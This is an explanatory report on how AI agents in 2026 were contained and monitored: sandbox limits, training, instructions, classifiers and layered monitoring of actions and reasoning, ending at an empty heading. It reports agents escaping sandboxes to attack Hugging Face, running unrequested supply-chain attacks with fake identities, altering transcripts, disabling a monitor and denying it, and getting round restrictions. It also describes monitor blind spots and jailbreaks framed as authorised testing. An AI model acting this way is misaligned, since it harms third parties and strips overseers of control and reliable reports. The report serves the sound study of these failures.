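A company can seal off a test, but customers buy agents to work on their files and accounts, so they have to decide how much access to give. *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the default limits OpenAI sets for Codex, its programming agent. Codex can change files in the user's project, except for a few protected ones, and can read widely elsewhere on the machine because programming tools depend on files all over it. Network access is off by default, which prevents Codex from directly uploading anything it has read, including passwords, but also stops it from downloading software it needs until the user allows it.

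An agent can also do harm within its limits. In OpenAI's example, an agent alters a tool in the project folder, and the user's editor later runs that tool outside the sandbox.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January, requires limits on network access and on changing files outside the project, but only recommends a separate kernel. The guidance is mainly about outsiders who plant instructions in what an agent reads, so a company worried about the agent itself finding flaws would have reason to be stricter.

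Limits on access matter most when neither the user nor the model notices an attack. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but asked it to send the user's cloud credentials elsewhere. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request appeared to come from its own user, so there was no sign of an attack for its training or a classifier to catch. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the upload. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the agent gets a limited credential that can be cancelled separately.

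If the possible damage is too great even with such limits, a company can decline to release the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April, though it expects wider release of similar models to become appropriate as other organisations strengthen their defences. But this protects people only from that company's models. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that smaller open models can match the leading ones if the software around them is good enough. Whoever runs such a model also chooses that software, and can leave out the sandbox.

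## Training, instructions and filters

Whether an agent misuses its access to real files and accounts depends partly on how the developer trained the model and what the operator told it to do. A separate filter may also block some of what it attempts. These restraints can make harm less likely, but they can't rule it out the way a missing network connection can.

### Training

Much of an agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a very large number of tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent will go beyond the limits of its task less often if the grader penalises it for doing so, but if the grader misses the violation, the agent may learn that going beyond them raises its score, as OpenAI's research model did before July.

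After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made wider use of graders that check for unsafe behaviour as well as success. It also set severity levels at which staff should intervene in a training run. In September it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests comparing the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests of whether the models obey restrictions ran without the production safeguards, so they mostly measure the effects of training.

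In one test, OpenAI gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby service that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. In another test, agents on a browsing task found a message board full of instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs. Astra used the board in 27 per cent of runs but never followed them.

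Astra did less well when it met an ordinary obstacle at work, such as an "access denied" error. It looked for a way around the restriction in 19 per cent of runs, against 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI points out that the stakes in this test were mostly low. The same training produced a rate of zero in the planted-flag test, which OpenAI designed after July with that month's failure in mind. OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to match the test, so the zero is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat the July failure. It is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because a company can only measure the situations it thinks of.

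Models can also behave well because they have noticed they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 per cent of its samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, suggests that some of the better behaviour may be a warning sign.

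### AISI's simulated supply-chain test

The strongest evidence against steady improvement comes from AISI. Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack, which slips malicious code into software that other people use. Mythos 5 had tried this on a real project in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were out of scope.

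The entire test was simulated. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the response to every command, including the websites and the developers that Astra tried to deceive. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra created fake identities and used fake accounts to argue against security reviews that had correctly found fault with its code.

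The model that did better in OpenAI's tests therefore did worse in AISI's. One possible reason is that completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is more skilled. But AISI says the wider range of unsanctioned attack activity was also more frequent in Astra than in earlier OpenAI models, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's training may have reduced the behaviour the company saw in July but not a different kind of overreach.

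The test doesn't show how often the released product would attack anyone, because AISI tested a pre-release version without the filters meant to block this behaviour, in a situation designed to elicit it. The completion rate also depends on how easily a simulated developer gives in, and in July the real maintainer refused the code. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it is right that its surroundings are simulated, the result is much less worrying. However, Anthropic's models had attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated. AISI concluded that Astra could "possibly" behave this way outside a simulation, and was running further experiments.

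Astra also tended to ask for permission, which neither older model did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person might have said no, but people leave agents running overnight and grant blanket permissions, so in real use someone won't always be there to answer.

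For what seems to be the same test, OpenAI reports 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's rate. AISI may have changed the scenario or tested another version of the model between OpenAI's publication on 3 September and its own on 28 September. The comparison between models is safer to use than either percentage alone.

### Instructions

Written instructions, such as the standing ones in a system prompt, are easy to add and worked well in AISI's test. When AISI rewrote the task to say more explicitly that the internet was off limits, the number of runs with out-of-scope attacks fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. With only two cases, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4 per cent. The Help Net Security headline is right that Astra sometimes attacked after being told not to, but the rate was far below 29.2 per cent.

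This supports Anthropic's view that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It also makes AISI's omission in July look more important. The July prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how they could use the open internet.

Instructions made less difference in OpenAI's tests of office work, where agents handled email, purchases and project files. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a policy that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, mostly because the model made far fewer unauthorised purchases and other transactions. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and its rate of leaking data did not fall. A written rule seems to help most when the model would otherwise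 misjudge what the user wanted, and less with the mistakes that remain after training. It also can't cover a situation its author didn't foresee.

A false instruction can do harm, as Irregular's did when it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

### Classifiers

A classifier checks an agent's requests and outputs without relying on the agent's judgement, so it can still block an agent that has decided to attack. OpenAI says its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, which is plausible because the task was openly about hacking.

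But filters work best when the danger is visible in the request. The spreadsheet and file-search tasks that led OpenAI's agents to misuse the package service in May did not ask for hacking, so a filter screening incoming requests for it would have had nothing to block. Detecting the danger would have required checking the agents' later commands, which individually can look like ordinary programming.

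People can also get past filters and refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. In December 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised AISI's testing. The time testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, but every system they tested still had some way round its safeguards. Several hours is an obstacle to a casual user but not to a determined criminal, who needs to succeed only once. A company can tighten its filters, but they will then block more legitimate security work.

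### "The safeguards were off"

OpenAI's main defence is that its agents attacked Hugging Face under conditions that no customer has. Willison, who has no stake in defending the company, made a similar point about AISI's July tests. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the tests ran with an open internet connection and no cyber classifiers. OpenAI used the argument again in December, after AISI published new results for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards.

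After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. It then compared the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its programming agent. With the Codex set-up, this rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline. The ChatGPT set-up also reduced it to less than 1 per cent.

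OpenAI made these measurements itself, after the event, and calls the Codex experiments preliminary. It doesn't give the baseline rate or the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the typical one. A drop is believable because AISI's rewritten instructions also produced a large one, but its size needs an outside check.

Even if the hundredfold fall is real, the number of cases left depends on the baseline and on how many times people run the model. The expected number of cases is the number of runs multiplied by one hundredth of the baseline rate. For an invented total of 10 million runs, it would be:

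| Baseline rate | Rate after a hundredfold fall | Expected cases in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |

The total is realistic because Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's comparison doesn't measure the baseline for ordinary work, which should be far lower than the baseline for the hardest hacking tasks.

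A simulation in the Astra system card comes closer. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex and had Astra complete the last step of each one, using the production software and system prompt. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would not expect the action and would strongly object to it. It flagged 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent would mean about 630 serious actions in a million such tasks.

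Most of these would not be escapes. In one example, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a script that allowed only reviewed code to go live, so that it could deploy unreviewed code as the user had asked. The monitor flagged nothing at its higher level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, zero in 54,218 is compatible with a rate of up to about 55 per million.

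The defence has another weakness. OpenAI attributes its hundredfold fall to the system prompt and the surrounding software, and doesn't mention classifiers. Testers have much less reason to leave out an instruction to stay within the task than to switch off a classifier, since an agent that leaves its task to attack another company isn't being measured on the task anyway. If OpenAI's figure is right, the company could have prevented much of the July behaviour with a better prompt.

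The defence also doesn't cover tests inside companies and their contractors, where most of the 2026 escapes happened. OpenAI has since accepted part of this point by barring its staff from using a new Astra model internally until it passes alignment tests.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling the user what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

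OpenAI could have released the model with its production prompt, filters and monitoring, but it didn't, which suggests the company doesn't regard those safeguards as a full substitute for a well-trained model. The reason may also have been commercial, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then describes its work badly. Either way, the decision shows that a newer model can fall short on staying within its limits only weeks after a release that OpenAI had presented as a step forward.

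The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI also found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted what the model refuses in response. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the models harder to control. His worry is reasonable, but the scores can't confirm it.

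### Do better-behaved models need weaker barriers?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against harmful behaviour by its models and describes monitoring as an additional layer. A good argument for this order is that engineers have to find and close every route out of a sandbox, whereas an agent that respects its limits won't look for one. Training also applies where barriers can't, such as when an agent has legitimate access to a customer's email and has to decide what to send.

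The opposing argument is that nobody can yet verify training well enough to rely on it. Astra's results ranged from no attacks on a planted flag to completed attacks in 29.2 per cent of AISI's runs. A network limit works the same way whether or not the agent thinks it is in a simulation. Copies of a model also share their training, so a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead many others.

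Containment depends both on how rarely agents try to escape and on how often barriers stop them. Suppose agents attempt an escape once in 100,000 runs, and the barriers stop 99 attempts in 100. Ten million runs would then produce 100 attempts and about one escape. There would be 100 escapes if the barriers were removed, or if they stayed and agents became a hundred times more likely to try.

Escape attempts will probably succeed more often as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in AISI's December results, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, a model that could do this would be more dangerous in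 the rare cases where its training failed. If more attempts succeeded, training would have to make attempts rarer just to keep the number of escapes the same.

Relying on training is therefore easiest to justify for products, which are useless without access, and hardest to justify for tests and training runs, where the developer can usually remove it. OpenAI has moved towards stricter barriers in its own research. It strengthened its alignment training over the summer, according to its *Path to Astra*. But it later paused training of its most capable systems again and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, Bloomberg reported.

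## Monitoring of actions and reasoning

A company may not notice that a barrier has failed, or that a well-trained model has misbehaved, unless it monitors what its agents do. Most of this monitoring is automated, and people see only a small part of the data collected.

### From the agent to a person

Network monitors are the oldest kind. They record which machines connect to each other and raise an alert when traffic or account use looks unusual. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a security tool of this sort. Such tools need no access to the model, but they can only flag unusual activity and reveal little about what an agent is trying to do.

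Other monitors read an agent's tool calls, meaning the commands it issues and the results it gets back. These show what the agent did, but often not why. A programming agent that searches a folder for passwords may be repairing a login page or planning to use the passwords. The chain of thought can show which, if the agent has written its reasons down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitoring the reasoning would have helped a great deal in July, because the agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds while carrying it out.

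Agents write far more than people can read, so AI models do most of the reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), posted on 29 October, describes four automated layers. The early layers use little enough computing power to run on a lot of traffic, and the later ones use more on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity as it runs | Pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5 per cent of the rest |
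| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls | Passes on signs of deception or unauthorised action |
| Investigating agent | The agent's full history, where available | Reconstructs what happened, running code in isolation if necessary |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript beside network logs and other records | Decides whether to alert a person |

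According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, even if this causes false alarms. The most advanced training runs and the company's internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

The random 5 per cent sample is a check for misbehaviour the probes don't recognise. If the probes miss some behaviour every time, the chance that the reviewer sees it at least once in n occurrences is 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 51 per cent after 14 occurrences and 95 per cent after 59. The sample is good for discovering a recurring problem, but a single escape the probes missed would have only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer.

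Cases that need attention get a severity level. At OpenAI, only cases at the highest level trigger an urgent alert to the security team member on call, who can then end the run. OpenAI also runs a version of the system on customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, but doesn't routinely send those cases to its own staff. Instead, the system can pause the conversation, and business customers can receive the alerts themselves.

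### Four kinds of failure

When people say that monitoring failed, they may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different repair.

OpenAI admits that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been reading chains of thought for some time, but mainly in its staff's use of coding agents, not in research. Fixing this requires monitoring more of the work and ensuring that the monitoring continues. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since seen several cases in which a monitored agent started a new job that had no monitor.

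A monitor can also miss an event while it is running. The clearest example from 2026 is Anthropic's trial, which replayed an old transcript to an AI monitor. The monitor accepted the agent's written belief that its target was simulated. OpenAI may have had a live case. Its monitoring had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July and was presumably still on when agents reached the internet on 8 July, but OpenAI's report mentions no further alert until 19 July.

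In other cases the monitor works but people misjudge what it has found. OpenAI's responders did this on 27 June, and more sensors would not have helped them.

Finally, the record itself may be wrong, which would mislead even a careful reader. Agents made some of the July transcripts inaccurate by altering them.

Two cases from October don't fit neatly under any of these. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that on 3 October a member of OpenAI's staff told a GPT-6.1 Sol agent not to send any messages about its task. The agent took this to include safety alerts, so its monitor kept recording findings but nobody received them. On 6 October a GPT-6 Astra agent that was moving a program to a new set-up removed the program's monitor, then denied it when the user asked.

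Both agents were doing ordinary engineering, not attacking anything. At OpenAI, ordinary engineering now includes work on the software that monitors agents. The company has set its automatic reviewer to block attempts to turn monitoring off. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior," the company wrote. It doesn't know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have some tendency to avoid it.

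### The altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues evaluated roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had altered at least 96 of them (about 7 per cent). The altered transcripts showed false results for some of the agents' commands. All the alterations were small-scale, and Wijk and colleagues describe them as tests that were easy to notice. OpenAI's report, however, states that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

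The two claims can both be true if they are about different things. A log that nobody has edited can still contain a result that was false when the system stored it. Wijk and colleagues found false results, but they never saw an agent succeed in changing the underlying record afterwards. OpenAI's sentence is correct if it means only that the record stayed intact.

If OpenAI meant that everything in the logs was accurate, its statement is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts that the company itself supplied. OpenAI could clarify this by saying whether its monitors read the same transcripts that it gave the investigators.

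The alterations probably did little harm, because the agents did not try to hide their reasoning. OpenAI says the agents' chains of thought were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive, and Wijk and colleagues could also see the preparations in the transcripts. A monitor might have been misled if it read only the results of commands, but reading the reasoning as well would have given it plenty of warning.

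The 7 per cent figure covers only agents that used the message board, where they shared the technique, so it doesn't apply to OpenAI's agents in general. The true share among those agents is probably higher, because the automated search missed several known cases. Wijk and colleagues also cannot rule out subtler alterations. They found no moderately serious attempts, however, and argue that agents capable of erasing all trace of their tampering would probably have left some along the way.

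Most of the transcripts also lack a small part of the agent's activity, partly because sandboxes were reset during the runs. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the main board.

A company can guard against a false record by comparing it with another one, such as network logs stored elsewhere. OpenAI's fourth layer does this for sensitive work. The comparison is reliable only if the agent really can't reach the other record. Wijk and colleagues note that by 19 July agents had administrator rights on the servers that held their message board, so they could probably have edited or deleted messages before OpenAI copied them the next day.

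### A replay of the July attack

OpenAI has greatly expanded its monitoring since July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring now covers all internal Codex traffic and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers most work with other models that OpenAI rates above GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the Hugging Face attack showed that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

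In August OpenAI claimed that if its new system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In October it reported that when it replayed the recorded behaviour through its current monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

OpenAI ran this retrospective test itself, on a known case, and no outsider has published a check of it. The company had also improved its searches for this type of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight", according to its August report. A monitor built by people who have studied an attack should catch that attack. The replay is good evidence that the warning signs were in the transcripts, but we can infer little from it about how often the system would catch something unfamiliar.

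The timing of the replay's alert is also puzzling. Agents reached a public web page at 00:06 on 8 July, and Hugging Face's server first leaked its settings at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after agents reached the page would have come about 76 hours before the leak, so OpenAI is probably counting from a later escape, perhaps the one on the night of 9 July. If so, agents may have been using the internet for nearly two days before the alert.

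A case from September is better evidence because nobody chose it in advance. When a model in training used DNS to reach the internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But this is a single success, and we can't tell from the cases the monitors caught how many they missed.

Outsiders have tested only the older system, OpenAI's internal agent monitoring as it stood until 21 July. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of stress tests that found several weaknesses.

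### How many flags are real

Real incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a company carries out 30,000 agent runs a day, and its monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Real incidents occur at the rate Anthropic first reported for its hacking tests, 2.1 per 100,000 runs, and the monitor catches all of them.

- False alarms per day: 30,000 × 0.01 = 300
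- Real incidents per day: 30,000 × 2.1/100,000 = 0.63
- Flags per real incident: (300 + 0.63)/0.63 ≈ 477

So the company gets about 300 flags a day, and about 1 in 477 is real. Checking them at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. Each person would see a real incident about once every ten working days and dismiss nearly 500 false alarms in between. They may well start dismissing flags too quickly.

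If a second automated reviewer checks every flag and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the false ones, the daily total falls to between three and four, of which about 1 in 6 is real. That number is manageable, which explains why OpenAI puts several layers of review in front of its staff. However, the second reviewer also discards a tenth of the real incidents, and the improvement depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes. If both are built on the same model, they may well wrongly flag the same harmless runs.

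OpenAI says that false alarms prevent it from keeping alerts on around the clock for all its work, and that only alerts from its most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

Monitoring depends heavily on agents writing down what they are doing. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that an AI monitor could catch models exploiting loopholes by reading their reasoning. It also reported that penalising a model for bad thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the model to hide its intent. That summer, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper that called monitoring models' reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

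OpenAI tries not to create that incentive. When a monitor flags an agent's run in training, the company neither lowers the run's reward nor removes it from the training. The drawback is that an agent may be rewarded for a run in which it misbehaved, unless a separate grader marks it down. Flags still influence training indirectly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff track how the number of flags changes during training and use this when deciding whether to continue or modify the training.

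In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* argued that a model is easier to supervise if it can't control what it writes in its reasoning. Six months later, the system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could read the model's reasoning, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra carried out sabotage tasks that the internal monitors didn't detect.

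OpenAI had told Astra to evade the monitors in those tests, so the tests measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI saw no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text. It therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because a model has to write more to work through a hard problem.

Astra also breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests, but the number of undetected attempts could still rise. If attempts halved while the share that monitors missed rose from 10 to 30 per cent, undetected attempts would increase by half.

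The trend may continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports a study by a team at OpenAI that examined two things that make reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which increases as the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some changes to its design. The second is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on other models' output. Both are imperfect measures, but the study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

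### Can detection keep up?

This study is the best support for Verma's argument that detection has fallen behind capability. The methods that make models more capable also seem to make their reasoning less informative. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi makes the related argument that a company that keeps finding problems, patching them and carrying on is "sitting on a time bomb", because each patch deals only with the latest failure.

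The usual reply is that automated review can scale with the number of agents. A company that runs ten times as many agents can run ten times as many reviewers, and can build them on better models as they become available. OpenAI says that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on Terra and Luna, two other models from the same generation. Part of the difference may be due to the instructions, which OpenAI had tuned for Sol. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have carried out a similar investigation in six days without AI reviewers.

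The investigators' experience supports the reply on volume but not on judgement. The AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One failed to make clear that a plainly malicious change to Hugging Face's code was deceptive. In Anthropic's trial, too, the monitor had believed the agent. The reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no case of a reviewer being deliberately misleading, but they could not rule out that some had been.

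Careful review is also expensive. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit, or roughly $300 per transcript. These transcripts were exceptionally long and the team analysed them in several ways, so routine monitoring should cost far less. But at $300 each, the company with 30,000 runs a day would spend about $9 million daily to review them all. In practice, it has to choose which runs to review closely, and it does so with the cheaper monitors, which are more likely to be wrong.

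Companies could help settle this disagreement by publishing how often their monitors catch planted incidents, with separate figures for each generation of models. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but its October post gave no detection rates.

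## How fast attacks now run

Monitoring helps only if there is still time to act on what it finds, and how much time there is depends on the attack. People often say that the new attacks run at "machine speed", which can refer to any of four things that investigators can measure separately:

1. Actions per minute: how many commands or requests the attacker issues.
2. Agents in parallel: how many of them work at the same time.
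3. Hours without rest: how long the work goes on without a person taking part.
4. Time from a flaw's publication to its use: how long defenders have to install a fix before somebody exploits the flaw.

An attack can be fast on one measure and slow on another. A program that guesses one password an hour is slow, but ten thousand copies running for a month make 7.2 million guesses.

### Actions per minute

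Hugging Face's log of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best public record of how fast one attack ran. According to the company's summary, quoted by Schneier, the first recovered action came at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, 6,466 minutes later. The daily totals add up to 17,613 actions, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which works out to about 2.7 actions a minute. Noze's daily counts show how much the pace varied.

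| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 2.9 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 1.3 |

These rates are modest. A person could type three commands a minute for a while, and ordinary scanning programs without AI send requests far faster. But one person would need more than 13 eight-hour shifts to cover the same period, and the agents kept working through four nights.

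The log doesn't cover all the agents. Hugging Face rebuilt it from records it recovered on one outside machine that the agents used as a base, and matched those records with its own platform's logs. An agent that worked elsewhere could have left no trace on that machine. The recovered actions average only about 25 for each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack, which is implausibly few for agents with very long transcripts.

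Wijk and colleagues count over 70,000 messages and files on the agents' message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. That is about nine a minute, more than three times the rate in Hugging Face's log. Many of the messages were about other projects, so the total doesn't measure attacks on Hugging Face, but it shows that the agents were much busier than the log suggests. Both records show the most activity on 11 July.

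An espionage campaign in 2025 reached a much higher rate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, used Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second. The peak may have been brief, since 6,000 requests at five a second would take only 20 minutes. Anthropic doesn't give an average for the whole campaign, so its figure can't be compared with Hugging Face's.

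### How GTG-1002 divided the work

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

An operator entered a target, and the group's software split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It did this for several targets at once and kept notes so that work could resume days later.

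Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as whether to go from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials to move further into a network, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude extracted a database over 2 to 6 hours, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

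If a four-hour attack needs ten minutes of an operator's attention, one person could in principle supervise 24 at once (240/10). The real number would be lower, because approval requests would sometimes arrive together and Claude's results needed checking. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

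The 80 to 90 per cent figure is imprecise. Anthropic inferred it from the volume, pace and pattern of requests, and doesn't say what counts as one unit of work. It could also see only what the group did with Claude, so the figure excludes any work people did with other tools, and the human share may have been larger. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI and its report recommends that security teams use AI for defence.

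### The operation against Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, Dream, an Israeli security firm, published research on an attack on Taiwan's government by a group of AI agents. Over four days, the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*. They also got into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

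Dream had an unusually good source, an archive of roughly 1,400 files that it says was the attackers' entire workspace. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the attackers built their system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. The system attacked in 12 waves and ran up to eight agents at a time, each with its own target or technique. AI Central reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems and searched vulnerability databases and security publications for attacks that might work. When one approach failed, the agents tried another.

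None of these totals requires great speed. Eighty-five accounts in 96 hours is fewer than one an hour, and 12 waves in four days is one every eight hours. But Dream's maximum of eight agents, running for the whole four days, would put in at most 768 hours of work, or about 19 forty-hour weeks for one person.

On 13 August, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack but did not blame a particular state, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* describes the operator as Chinese-speaking, which is not enough to identify a government. Dream's four days fall in early July, but Codekeeper's *Taiwan Hit by AI-Assisted Cyber-Attack Targeting Government Agencies* reports that the ministry dates the start to 20 July. The dates may refer to different stages of one campaign, or 20 July may be when the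 ministry noticed the activity.

The claim that the attack was fully autonomous also needs qualifying. The AI Incident Database records that Taiwan confirmed an "AI-assisted" campaign, a weaker description. AI Central writes that the agents expanded the operation "without human direction", but also reports that the attackers got past the models' safeguards by presenting the job as authorised testing. So people at least assembled the system and got past the safeguards, even if they left the agents alone after that. Dream stands to gain from concern about such attacks, but it has good evidence of how the agents worked. The ministry's confirmation supports the claim that AI aided the attack, but not each of Dream's figures.

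### Work that continues overnight

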